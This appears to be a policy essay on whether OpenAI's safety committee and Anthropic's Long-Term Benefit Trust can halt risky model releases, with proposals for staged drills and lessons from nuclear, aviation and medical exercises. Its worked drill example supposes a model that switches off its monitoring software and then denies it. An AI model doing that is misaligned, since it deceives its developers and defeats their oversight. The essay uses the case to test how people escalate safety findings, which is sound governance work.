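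Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, SSC member D'Angelo held a personal stake in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreements. These ties make it harder for outsiders to rely on the directors' independence, though they don't show that any of them has put a business interest ahead of safety.

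The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the SSC oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations. By September it had not appointed a chief executive. The agreements require the company to provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost, but the contract that sets out this support is not public. Any staff the company does provide may still depend on it for their careers.

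Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the Foundation was not set up to do. Not For Private Gain still found the description worrying because it left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company.

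The legal terms are also hard to assess from outside. The SSC has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution, apparently from September 2024, that defines the committee's powers. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the SSC's rights would survive the sale.

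If the company released a model in defiance of the SSC, the Foundation could presumably try to enforce the contract. But most of the people deciding whether to sue would be directors of the company. The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. But a release can be completed in a day, so the attorneys general could act in time only if somebody told them about the dispute immediately.

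California sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so a victory would not by itself settle whether a court would enforce a halt ordered by the SSC. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted correspondence. If that is right, an attorney general would struggle to find out if the company ignored its own committee.

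### The deadlines of October 2026

Two of OpenAI's commitments were due around the end of October 2026: to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and to publish a first annual report on the company's progress towards its mission.

OpenAI met the first commitment seven weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He had also been one of the LTBT's first trustees. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. If the SSC's other four members have stayed, three of its five members now sit on both boards and two sit only on the Foundation's.

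His expertise addresses part of the information problem, because he can judge for himself whether the company's safety tests are adequate. But he is another part-time member, and he remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now have no seat on the company's board, and suggested that OpenAI had made the appointment for public relations after the Hugging Face breach. But a company looking only for a compliant director would probably not have chosen someone who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

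OpenAI had not published the annual report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and in early December it was still unclear whether the company had. The group had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what staff it had, and what it had known about earlier security failures before the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders could judge the SSC better from those answers than from another statement of its powers.

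OpenAI's statements address only some of these criticisms. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it argued that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Taylor said the appointment would strengthen the SSC's work. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The appointment announcement does not mention staff for the committee or the text of its contract with the company.

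### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision: D'Angelo, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and two outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo still has a seat, as Inside Philanthropy noted.

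OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. It reinstated him because the employees could leave together for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them, and the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff.

The directors also lacked information. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, who joined as chair when Altman returned, replied by citing a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The review, completed in March 2024, found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace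 of development, and found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning major stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

The episode is therefore poor evidence about a veto over a single release. Nobody was asking OpenAI to hold back a particular model, and the board never gave employees a detailed safety case that might have won them over. Few employees would be likely to resign over a three-week delay, but they had much more to lose from the dismissal, which put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

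If a chief executive ignores a halt, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, and the 2023 crisis suggests that a dismissal might not last. Even an unreliable threat of dismissal can deter him, though. If losing the job would be 20 times as bad for him as delaying the launch, he would do better to accept the delay whenever the chance of a lasting dismissal was above 5%.

But he may also doubt that the directors would risk another revolt over one model. As Schelling argued, a threat only deters if the other side expects it to be carried out. The October 2025 agreements help because they let SSC members take an ignored halt to two attorneys general without first removing anyone, an option the 2023 board did not have.

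Shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal and every share counted equally, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Even then, a dismissed director could keep a seat on the Foundation's board and the SSC. Shareholders cannot vote to remove Kolter or Christiano. The greater risk to those two probably comes from their fellow Foundation directors, since nonprofit boards usually choose their own members.

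### Anthropic's trust elects the directors

After the OpenAI crisis, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said the same thing could never happen at Anthropic. One reason was that even directors chosen by the LTBT owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders. This could reassure investors, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that the trust would be much of a check.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 with five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. They were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that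 the number of directors they could elect was to grow as Anthropic met milestones based on time and how much money it had raised.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the current structure. The LTBT can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the board. The company's seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the chair of the board.

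The LTBT would have to use these powers in several steps to stop a release. Suppose the trustees believe a model is unsafe and learn that Anthropic will release it in ten days. They cannot order a delay, but they can urge the Class T directors to vote for one and replace those directors if they refuse. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive to wait. The formal steps might take only days, but the trustees would probably need more than ten days to find qualified people willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. The power to elect directors is therefore better suited to changing a company's course over a year than to stopping an imminent release.

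Anthropic's directors would also have more to weigh than OpenAI's, who must set financial interests aside when deciding safety questions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. An Anthropic director could lawfully count lost revenue as a reason to go ahead with a release, but stockholders' interests need not prevail. Delaware law generally protects directors of such companies who make an informed and disinterested decision, even an expensive one, so a board that delayed a profitable model for good safety reasons would have a strong defence.

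### Who can change the trust, and what it can find out

The trust's powers can be changed. The 2023 design included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages at the time, so outsiders could not tell how hard the failsafe would be to use. The arrangements filed in 2026 give employees a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

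If Mowshowitz is right, employees would decide the outcome of a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive, without a formal vote. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of the company's stated concern about risk, so they may be more sympathetic to a safety objection, but their savings also depend on the company's share price.

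In April 2026, Anthropic gave the LTBT better access to information through version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must receive regular briefings. It also has the power to approve the choice of reviewers, so the trustees can get a second opinion from someone the company could not pick alone. But a model can come out between Risk Reports, before any reviewer has examined it, and a critical review does not stop a release unless the directors act on it.

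Critics also complained early on that the trust had chosen only one of the board's five directors when it was entitled to choose three. After departures left the trust with three trustees, critics pointed out that none of them had technical expertise in AI. Directors chosen by the trust now form a majority of the board, which partly answers the first complaint. Mowshowitz still considers the trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. On that view, the trustees might act against fraud or a reckless executive, but would be less likely to challenge the company's technical judgement that a model was safe enough.

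Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further and argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interests, despite their different structures. Kolter's two delays are a possible counterexample, but only if OpenAI lost something its leadership wanted because of them. There seems to be no comparable public record of the LTBT opposing a release or removing a director. Its defenders can reply that a trust able to replace most of the board may influence executives without ever using that power, but the public record would look the same if the trustees had no influence.

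### How the two bodies score

The scores below rate the public evidence that each body meets each need. A score of 2 means good evidence, 1 means partial evidence or a significant gap, and 0 means little or no evidence.

| Need | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | 1: the chair and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, but other members also direct the company | 2: trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic |
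| Its own information | 1: the chair sees what company directors see, but relies largely on company briefings | 1: regular briefings and a right to request outside reviews |
| Staff | 0: no known dedicated staff | 0: no known dedicated staff |
| Legal force over a release | 2: an explicit power to halt, backed by agreements with two states, though the contract is unpublished | 1: no direct power, but it elects and removes a majority of directors |
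| Survival after use | 1: Kolter remained chair after two delays, but no contested halt is known | 0: no known use against management, and founders and employees may be able to overrule it |

The SSC scores 5 out of 10 in total and the LTBT scores 4, but the lowest scores matter more than the totals, because a committee with a perfect legal right to halt a release can't use it if nobody has time to find the problem. Staffing is also the cheapest of the five needs to meet. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten full-time analysts at $500,000 each would cost 0.5% of that, and under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company should be paying for the support the Foundation reasonably needs.

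## Drills that follow a safety concern to a decision

Written rules and board structures establish who is supposed to stop a release, and a drill lets an observer watch those people try. OpenAI and Anthropic once included drills in their safety policies, but both have since dropped or downgraded them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would call for them, and the Preparedness team, which tested models for severe risks, would manage them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to learn how to stress-test its response "against the pressures of our business or our culture", which shows it recognised that commercial pressure could distort a safety decision.

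Under the plan, OpenAI's leadership would have the final say on the drills, as with decisions about models, unless the board stepped in. This was a weakness because a chief executive could cancel or soften a drill meant to test whether they would accept a halt.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. It said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, and continuous assessment of how well those safeguards work. One reasonable argument for this change is that a yearly drill produces only a day or two of evidence, while red-teamers can work all year and examine every new model.

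Red-teaming a model's safeguards doesn't test whether the leadership would give up a launch date. The nearest thing to a drill in the 2025 version is an illustrative check, in an appendix, of whether people reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. That covers noticing a problem and responding to it, but not a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI also kept a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, in which the SAG reviews a report quickly and its chair coordinates with the leadership. Without drills, the first real emergency may be the first time anyone tries the procedure under pressure.

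In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company has since begun to rewrite the framework, so drills could return. It is less clear who would run them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

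Anthropic made a firmer promise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025, Anthropic committed to run exercises to make sure it was ready for incidents. It named three kinds of incident:

- a model reaches a capability threshold and the company has to pause training;
- a security breach involves the model's weights;
- users find a severe way round the safeguards of a released model, and the company may have to restrict access.

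The first and third would have rehearsed a halt. The policy didn't specify how often the exercises would take place or whether Anthropic would publish the results.

Anthropic removed the promise to hold exercises in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The change log doesn't list the removal, and the current version, 3.4, doesn't restore the promise. The outside reviewers who check Anthropic's procedures each year therefore no longer have that promise to check. Anthropic may still hold exercises, on its own initiative or under its separate compliance framework for California.

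Anthropic also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. None of the public goals listed in October 2026 involves rehearsing a halt, although the company redacts parts of the public version. A company could report a drill the way Anthropic reported on an earlier goal. That goal was to build internal red-teaming that found more than Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. In October, Anthropic reported that its automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. A goal such as "stop a staged release within 12 hours" could also have a target, a deadline and a published result.

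No AI company appears to have published the results of a drill on halting a release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds a wider pattern in which frontier safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the ability to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since the benefits of preparation are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever prepares. Mengesha proposes that companies and other actors show each other their plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning into action. A drill would test whether a company follows such a plan.

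### Discussion exercises, functional exercises and live tests

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, a facilitator describes a crisis, and the people who would handle it say what they would do. The exercise takes an afternoon, puts no product at risk, and is good at exposing confusion about the rules. For example, Anthropic's RSP has no rule for a deadlock between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a facilitator asked them both what happens when they disagree and got different answers, the company would have found a serious problem.

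In a functional exercise, staff do the work instead of describing it. They send the messages, call the meetings and operate the shutdown tools, usually on a copy of the system. Everyone knows it is an exercise, and the real launch goes ahead as planned. The drill measures how long each step takes and shows where a report gets stuck, for instance when the only person who can approve a shutdown is on a flight.

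In an unannounced live test, a small group of planners puts a seeded finding, a made-up but realistic safety result, into the preparations for a real release. Only they know it is false. The people who handle it believe a real launch is at stake, so their behaviour is much better evidence of what they would do in a crisis. This is also the riskiest kind of drill, because it can delay a product, cause unnecessary alarm and damage trust between colleagues. The company can reduce the damage to trust by telling staff in advance that such tests will happen, without giving dates.

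A company that has never run a drill would do better to start with a discussion exercise, which takes less effort than a live test and can also reveal that nobody knows who can stop a release.

### How to run a drill, from scenario to report

The planners first choose a scenario and write down the right response to it. This is hard when the finding is ambiguous, because a decision to launch can then be reasonable. One solution is to show the invented evidence to five experts who are not taking part, and to use it only if at least four of them would hold the release. The scenario should also involve a release that people care about, because leaders may defer to safety staff on minor products but investigate the flagship ones themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests.

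A company could pass every such test by stopping for any alarm, which would make its safety process useless. The planners should therefore sometimes plant a finding that looks worrying but doesn't justify a halt. If staff know that some planted findings are harmless, they can't assume that stopping is always right.

Next, someone plants the finding where a real one would appear, such as in the logs of an overnight safety test. Security teams already use similar methods. The safeguards Anthropic planned in October 2024 included decoys, such as fake model weights, that help reveal an intruder who tries to reach them. The planners keep a sealed record of the planted finding so they can later prove it was false and remove every copy.

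Timing starts when the finding becomes visible to the first person who should notice it. The planners should take the times from system logs and messages, because people who acted late tend to remember acting earlier than they did.

Then somebody has to argue for the launch, or the exercise leaves out the commercial pressure that OpenAI mentioned in 2023. In a live test, colleagues will probably argue for it without prompting. In a functional exercise, the planners can assign the role to the real head of product, with real figures for lost sales and a rival's expected release date. The advocate should outrank the person who raised the concern, because people often hesitate to contradict a superior.

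An observer records who made the decision, what information they had, who objected and what reasons they gave. The record should distinguish a halt from a conditional launch, such as a release to a few customers, because otherwise a company can describe almost any outcome as a compromise.

The drill continues after the decision, because engineers still have to show that they can carry it out. For an unreleased model, they cancel the scheduled launch and confirm that no automatic process will restart it. For a released one, they switch a test copy of the service, or a small share of real traffic, back to an older model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP described such a replacement for cases where the company couldn't make a model safe in time. Companies also sell models through other firms' cloud services, so engineers need to check that these partners can withdraw the model too. 日本時事新聞 reported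 that OpenAI needs 35 seconds to stop a research model's output, which is a useful measurement but doesn't cover customers or partners.

Ending the drill safely also takes planning. The drill leader needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real", in case a genuine emergency happens at the same time. At the end, the leader tells everyone involved that the finding was false, removes it from the records and checks that nobody has acted on it outside the company, since an employee who believes a danger is real might reasonably contact a regulator or a journalist. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to tell directors about safety reports from employees, so a false finding left in the records could end up in an official briefing.

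Finally, the planners write a report that compares the result with the pass mark they set beforehand. It should give the time of each step, quote the messages in which information was lost, and say who will fix each problem and by when. The report should go to the board committee as well as the chief executive, because the chief executive's decision may be what failed. An outside examiner would make the report more credible.

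### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to release its flagship model at 10:00 on Thursday. Its board's safety committee authorises an unannounced test. The chief executive knows that the committee runs such tests but not when. The company passes if it pauses the release within 12 hours and keeps it paused until the safety group accepts an explanation of the finding.

| Time | What happens | Step |
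|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | The drill leader plants a false result in the test logs: in 6 of 200 runs, the model switched off its monitoring software and then denied it. | Clock starts |
| 11:00 | An engineer notices the result and checks the logs again. | 1. Notice |
| 12:00 | The engineer tells the head of testing. | 2. Report |
| 15:00 | The head of testing sends the safety group a summary that mentions "monitoring anomalies in 3% of runs" but leaves out the denials. | 2. Report |
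| 17:00 | The safety group asks for the original logs, finds the denials and recommends a halt to the chief executive. | 2. Report |
| 18:00 | The head of product argues for launching on time, because a rival is about to release a model and a week's delay would cost $40 million. | 3. Decide |
| 19:00 | The chief executive puts the release on hold. | 3. Decide |
| 20:00 | Engineers cancel the scheduled launch and switch a test copy of the service back to the old model in 12 minutes. | 4. Carry out |
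| Wednesday 09:00 | The head of product proposes releasing the model to 50 large customers at noon. The chief executive agrees without asking the safety group, which still has no explanation for the denials. | 5. Hold |
| 10:00 | The drill leader ends the test before any customer gets access. | Drill closes |

The first four steps succeeded, and the fifth failed. The chief executive ordered a halt after 10 hours, within the 12-hour limit, but the halt lasted only 14 hours. The planners would have recorded a pass if they had ended the drill on Tuesday evening.

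The second step also nearly failed. "Monitoring anomalies" could mean a software fault, but a model that switches off its monitor and denies it may be deceiving its developers. The safety group learned what the model had done only because someone asked for the logs, and a busier group might not have asked. The company could fix this by requiring the original evidence to accompany every summary. It could fix the fifth step by requiring the safety group's written agreement before anyone lifts a hold. That would transfer real power to the safety group, so the chief executive's response to the proposal would help show whether the company is willing to let the group halt a deployment.

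### Four measures

Time to escalation runs from when the finding first appears to when it reaches someone who can halt the release. In the example, this took 8 hours. Time to decision runs from then until a decision is recorded, which took 2 hours. Delays in the two stages usually have different remedies. Slow escalation points to unclear channels or nervous managers, while a slow decision suggests that the decision-maker is unavailable, poorly informed or unwilling.

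Both times matter only relative to the launch date. Eight hours is fast enough if the launch is two days away but too slow if it is six hours away.

The share of findings lost is the number of planted findings that never reach a decision-maker in recognisable form, divided by the total number planted. The share of objections overridden is the number of times a senior person goes ahead despite a safety objection, divided by the number of objections that reach a decision-maker.

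Suppose a company plants ten serious findings over several years. Nobody notices two of them, and a manager withholds another, so the share lost is 30%. The other seven reach the chief executive with an objection from the safety staff. The chief executive overrides two of those objections, so the share overridden is 2/7, or 29%. Five of the ten findings lead to a halt.

A second company also plants ten findings. It loses seven, and its chief executive accepts the three objections that get through. Its share overridden is zero, which looks better than the first company's 29%, but only three findings lead to a halt. Its staff may have learned to report only the problems that the chief executive will accept. Anyone who publishes the share overridden should therefore also publish the share lost.

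Leaving out lost findings also makes reporting look faster than it is. Suppose the first company's seven successful reports took 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 20 and 30 hours, a median of 8 hours. If the company also counts the three findings that never arrived, treating them as slower than any of the others, the median of all ten is 14.5 hours, almost twice as long.

### Nuclear plants and Google

American nuclear power plants have run graded emergency exercises for decades. The government tightened the requirements after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when confusion among operators and authorities made the response worse. The rules described below are as they stood in 2025.

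Each plant holds a major exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between. The staff respond to a simulated accident whose details the planners have kept secret. They must rate its severity on a four-level scale, alert state and local authorities, and recommend measures such as evacuation. They have 15 minutes to classify the emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 minutes to notify the authorities.

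Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch the plant's staff, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the state and local response. The plant must also critique its own performance, and the NRC checks whether it caught the important mistakes, so a plant can be faulted for overlooking an error as well as for making one. An AI company could copy this by asking its staff to assess a drill before they see the examiner's findings.

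The NRC also tracks the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations that each plant gets right and on time over two years. If that share falls below 90%, the plant faces closer supervision. After a serious failure in the local response, the authorities have 120 days to correct it, which can mean repeating part of the exercise. The NRC can also order a repeat at the plant. If it concludes that emergency plans no longer offer reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody fixes them within four months, it decides whether to shut the reactor down.

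The exercises therefore have the main features of a pre-commitment test, including a numerical pass mark, outside evaluators and known consequences. They are weaker evidence about willingness to bear a cost. The staff know the date, and they usually respond in a simulator while the real reactor keeps producing electricity, so declaring a simulated emergency costs the owner almost nothing.

Google's disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT, come closer to real disruption. Google began them in 2006 and has held them regularly since, often over several days. In a typical scenario, an earthquake cuts off the company's California headquarters, and teams elsewhere have to keep its services running without it. Some tests are simulations, but in others engineers switch off real systems. The tests also cover how staff respond, including whether a backup team knows it is in charge and can get approval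 for emergency spending. Planners review the tests beforehand and can stop one that starts to harm users.

DiRT shows that a large technology company can accept some risk to its live services to find weaknesses, which answers the complaint that unannounced tests are too disruptive for a business. But everyone at Google wants a failed data centre restored, while some colleagues of safety staff who object to a launch want the objection overruled. Google's tests are therefore a good model for carrying out a halt but a weaker one for deciding whether to halt.

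### People who know a drill is fake

The main objection to drills is that when people know an exercise is fake, it tests whether they know the procedure but not whether they are willing to lose money.

This is right about passes in announced drills, which are weak evidence that the chief executive would honor a veto. Failures are more informative because they can expose a broken escalation path. If staff can't find the person with the power to halt a release when the afternoon is quiet and everyone is trying to help, they are unlikely to manage it the night before a launch.

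Uncertainty also helps. If leaders know that some alarming findings are seeded but can't tell which, they have to treat each one as possibly a test. Suppose a chief executive would lose $100 million by halting a real launch, and expects to lose only $40 million, on average, by ignoring the warning. Left alone, this person would launch. Now suppose that a fraction p of such findings are seeded, that failing a test would cost $200 million in lost trust and a postponed release, and that halting for one costs $5 million. Halting is the cheaper choice if

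p × (200 − 5) > (1 − p) × (100 − 40),

which is true when p is above about 24%. On these invented figures, a company would have to fake roughly one in four serious warnings to change the chief executive's behaviour. That is a lot. Staff might start to assume that any alarming result was a test, and real warnings would then get less attention. A heavier penalty for failing would allow fewer fakes: at $1 billion, the threshold falls to about 6%.

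The calculation assumes that the chief executive chooses only once. In practice, they could call a brief halt, wait to see whether the drill leader appears, and lift the halt if the leader doesn't. In the worked example, a test that ended on Tuesday evening would have missed this behaviour. Live tests therefore need to last long enough for a halt to become inconvenient, and the planners should vary their length.

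A company can also make the drill cost money by delaying a real product. If the chief executive accepts a delay that costs $5 million, that is good evidence that they are willing to lose that much, though a much larger loss might still change the decision. The drill report should therefore give the cost of the delay alongside the time it took. Few boards would spend $100 million on a test, so evidence about losses that large will have to come mostly from real disputes.

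## What staged tests of people and reporting channels have found

AI companies have published no results from drills on halting a release, but researchers in aviation and medicine have secretly staged a superior's mistake in front of pilots, nurses or junior doctors who could have stopped it, and recorded who intervened. Another researcher sent invented concerns to corporate hotlines to see what response they got.

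### Copilots whose captain stopped flying

At United Airlines, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains in a flight simulator feign subtle incapacitation, a quiet or partial loss of function that leaves a pilot looking well. Each captain did this at a set point on the final approach, in poor weather, and the first officer (the copilot) didn't know it was an act. *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (Foushee, 1984) reports that about 25% of the flights "hit the ground" because the first officer didn't take control. American accident investigators, quoted by the design researcher Don Norman in *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, reported that crews took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

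A first officer is entitled to take over from a captain who can't fly, so the first officers in these crashes had the authority to intervene but either noticed too late or hesitated to use it. Copilots can hesitate even when the captain isn't intimidating. Foushee describes a copilot who was slow to correct a captain for climbing through his assigned altitude. The copilot called the captain approachable and blamed the delay on a habit, common among copilots, of double-checking everything before speaking.

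A real crash on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, in 1979 followed the same pattern. The captain apparently became incapacitated while landing, and the first officer, a new hire still on probation, did not take over. The captain was also a senior executive of the airline and rarely answered his copilots' calls, so his silence didn't seem strange. The captain died, and the first officer and six passengers were seriously injured. Safety staff at an AI company are in a similar position if the person they may have to stop controls their jobs and often ignores their messages.

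*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes a series of 81 simulated incapacitations, apparently from the same research programme. The series showed that pilots needed a way to detect subtle incapacitation early and a plan for dealing with it. United introduced the two-communication rule to help crews detect it, and *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) reproduces the rule. Crew members should suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one about a significant departure from the flight path or standard procedure. They can therefore count unanswered messages instead of making a difficult judgement about a superior. An AI company could adopt a similar rule that stops a release if the chief executive has twice failed to answer a written safety objection.

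Later results were far better. In 1984 the medical director of a British airline reported on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations staged during routine simulator checks. Nothing else went wrong with the aircraft in about 800 of them, and only 1 in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. That is a hundredth of the rate at United, but training can't explain all of the improvement, because the crews could anticipate the test. The ICAO chapter allows for this when it calculates how much medical risk to accept in a pilot, by assuming that 1 in 100 real incapacitations at a critical moment would cause a fatal accident, four times the rate in the simulator. Results from announced drills at AI companies need a similar adjustment, though nobody has the data to say how large.

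Experience on real flights also supports the training. A survey of scheduled American airlines from 1993 to 1998 recorded five deaths in the cockpit, and none led to aircraft damage or an operational incident. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, recommends that crews keep practising in simulators for a pilot's incapacitation.

A captain who is awake and disagrees is harder to overrule. According to Pope, most flight managers add to United's rule a sentence telling the other pilot to take command if safety is about to be compromised. If the captain is healthy and determined, the two pilots could end up fighting over the controls, so for such cases managers tell the other pilot only to be prepared to take command.

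*Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) quotes the American Airlines manual, which made first officers responsible for warning the captain whenever they thought the aircraft was in danger, however often the captain ignored them. The captain could disregard the warnings but could not order the first officer to stop giving them. Besco, a retired American Airlines captain, argued that copilots would fall silent without this kind of support from management. He also pointed out that copilots had no agreed phrase for taking over from a captain, whereas every pilot understands a captain who says "I've got it".

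Like the healthy captain, a chief executive who wants to launch a model will answer every message. A duty to object would protect safety staff from blame for objecting, but the chief executive would still make the decision. Safety staff could also use an agreed phrase. Anthropic's RSO has to approve relevant deployments, but the RSP doesn't set out a standard notice of refusal that would require engineers to wait.

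Superiors can also influence a decision without giving an order. Fabre and colleagues (2022) asked 17 student pilots, all close to qualifying, to decide in 50 scenarios whether to land or abandon the approach. The students decided first alone and then beside an Airbus A380 captain, who followed a script and chose to land in all but the most extreme cases. According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the students became more willing to take risks when paired with the captain. A company could reduce this effect by having safety staff record their recommendation before they hear what the chief executive wants.

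### Nurses who received a dangerous order

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested 22 nurses on duty in hospital wards. A man telephoned each nurse, introduced himself as a doctor she had never met, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules prohibited medication orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it. The capsules contained only sugar, and an observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

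Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 other nurses, and 10 said they would refuse. At that rate, about 18 of the 22 nurses on the wards would have refused, but only one did. A survey asking safety staff whether they would object to a dangerous release could be just as misleading.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, got almost the opposite result. A caller who gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the drug as ordered.

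Both samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for obedience runs from about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's study and from about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's. The cause is less certain, because several conditions changed at once and nurses' attitudes to doctors may have changed over the decade. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the nurses more obedient, so their knowledge of the drug and their chance to consult colleagues are likelier explanations. A company can control both by giving safety staff the original test results and letting them discuss a finding with one another before they answer an executive who wants to proceed.

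### Junior anaesthetists and a senior's error

Researchers can use simulated surgery to examine more closely how well people object. Friedman and colleagues (2015), in *Power and Conflict*, put 34 anaesthesia trainees through a staged breathing emergency in which a senior anaesthetist, in fact an actor following a script, made plainly wrong decisions. He was strict and dismissive with some trainees and open and friendly with others. Each trainee had four opportunities to challenge him, and raters scored the challenges on a six-point scale. The trainees' median best score was 3.0 with the strict senior and 3.5 with the friendly one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most trainees in both groups failed to challenge him effectively.

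Teaching trainees to challenge a superior helped more than a friendly senior did. Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Challenging Authority During an Emergency*, randomly assigned 50 trainees to a session on how to challenge a superior or to general crisis management teaching. Two weeks later, in a similar emergency, the median score was 5.0 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainees to use a two-challenge rule borrowed from aviation and to object by stating a concern and then asking for the other person's reasoning. The trainees' challenges to senior doctors improved in a second simulated case.

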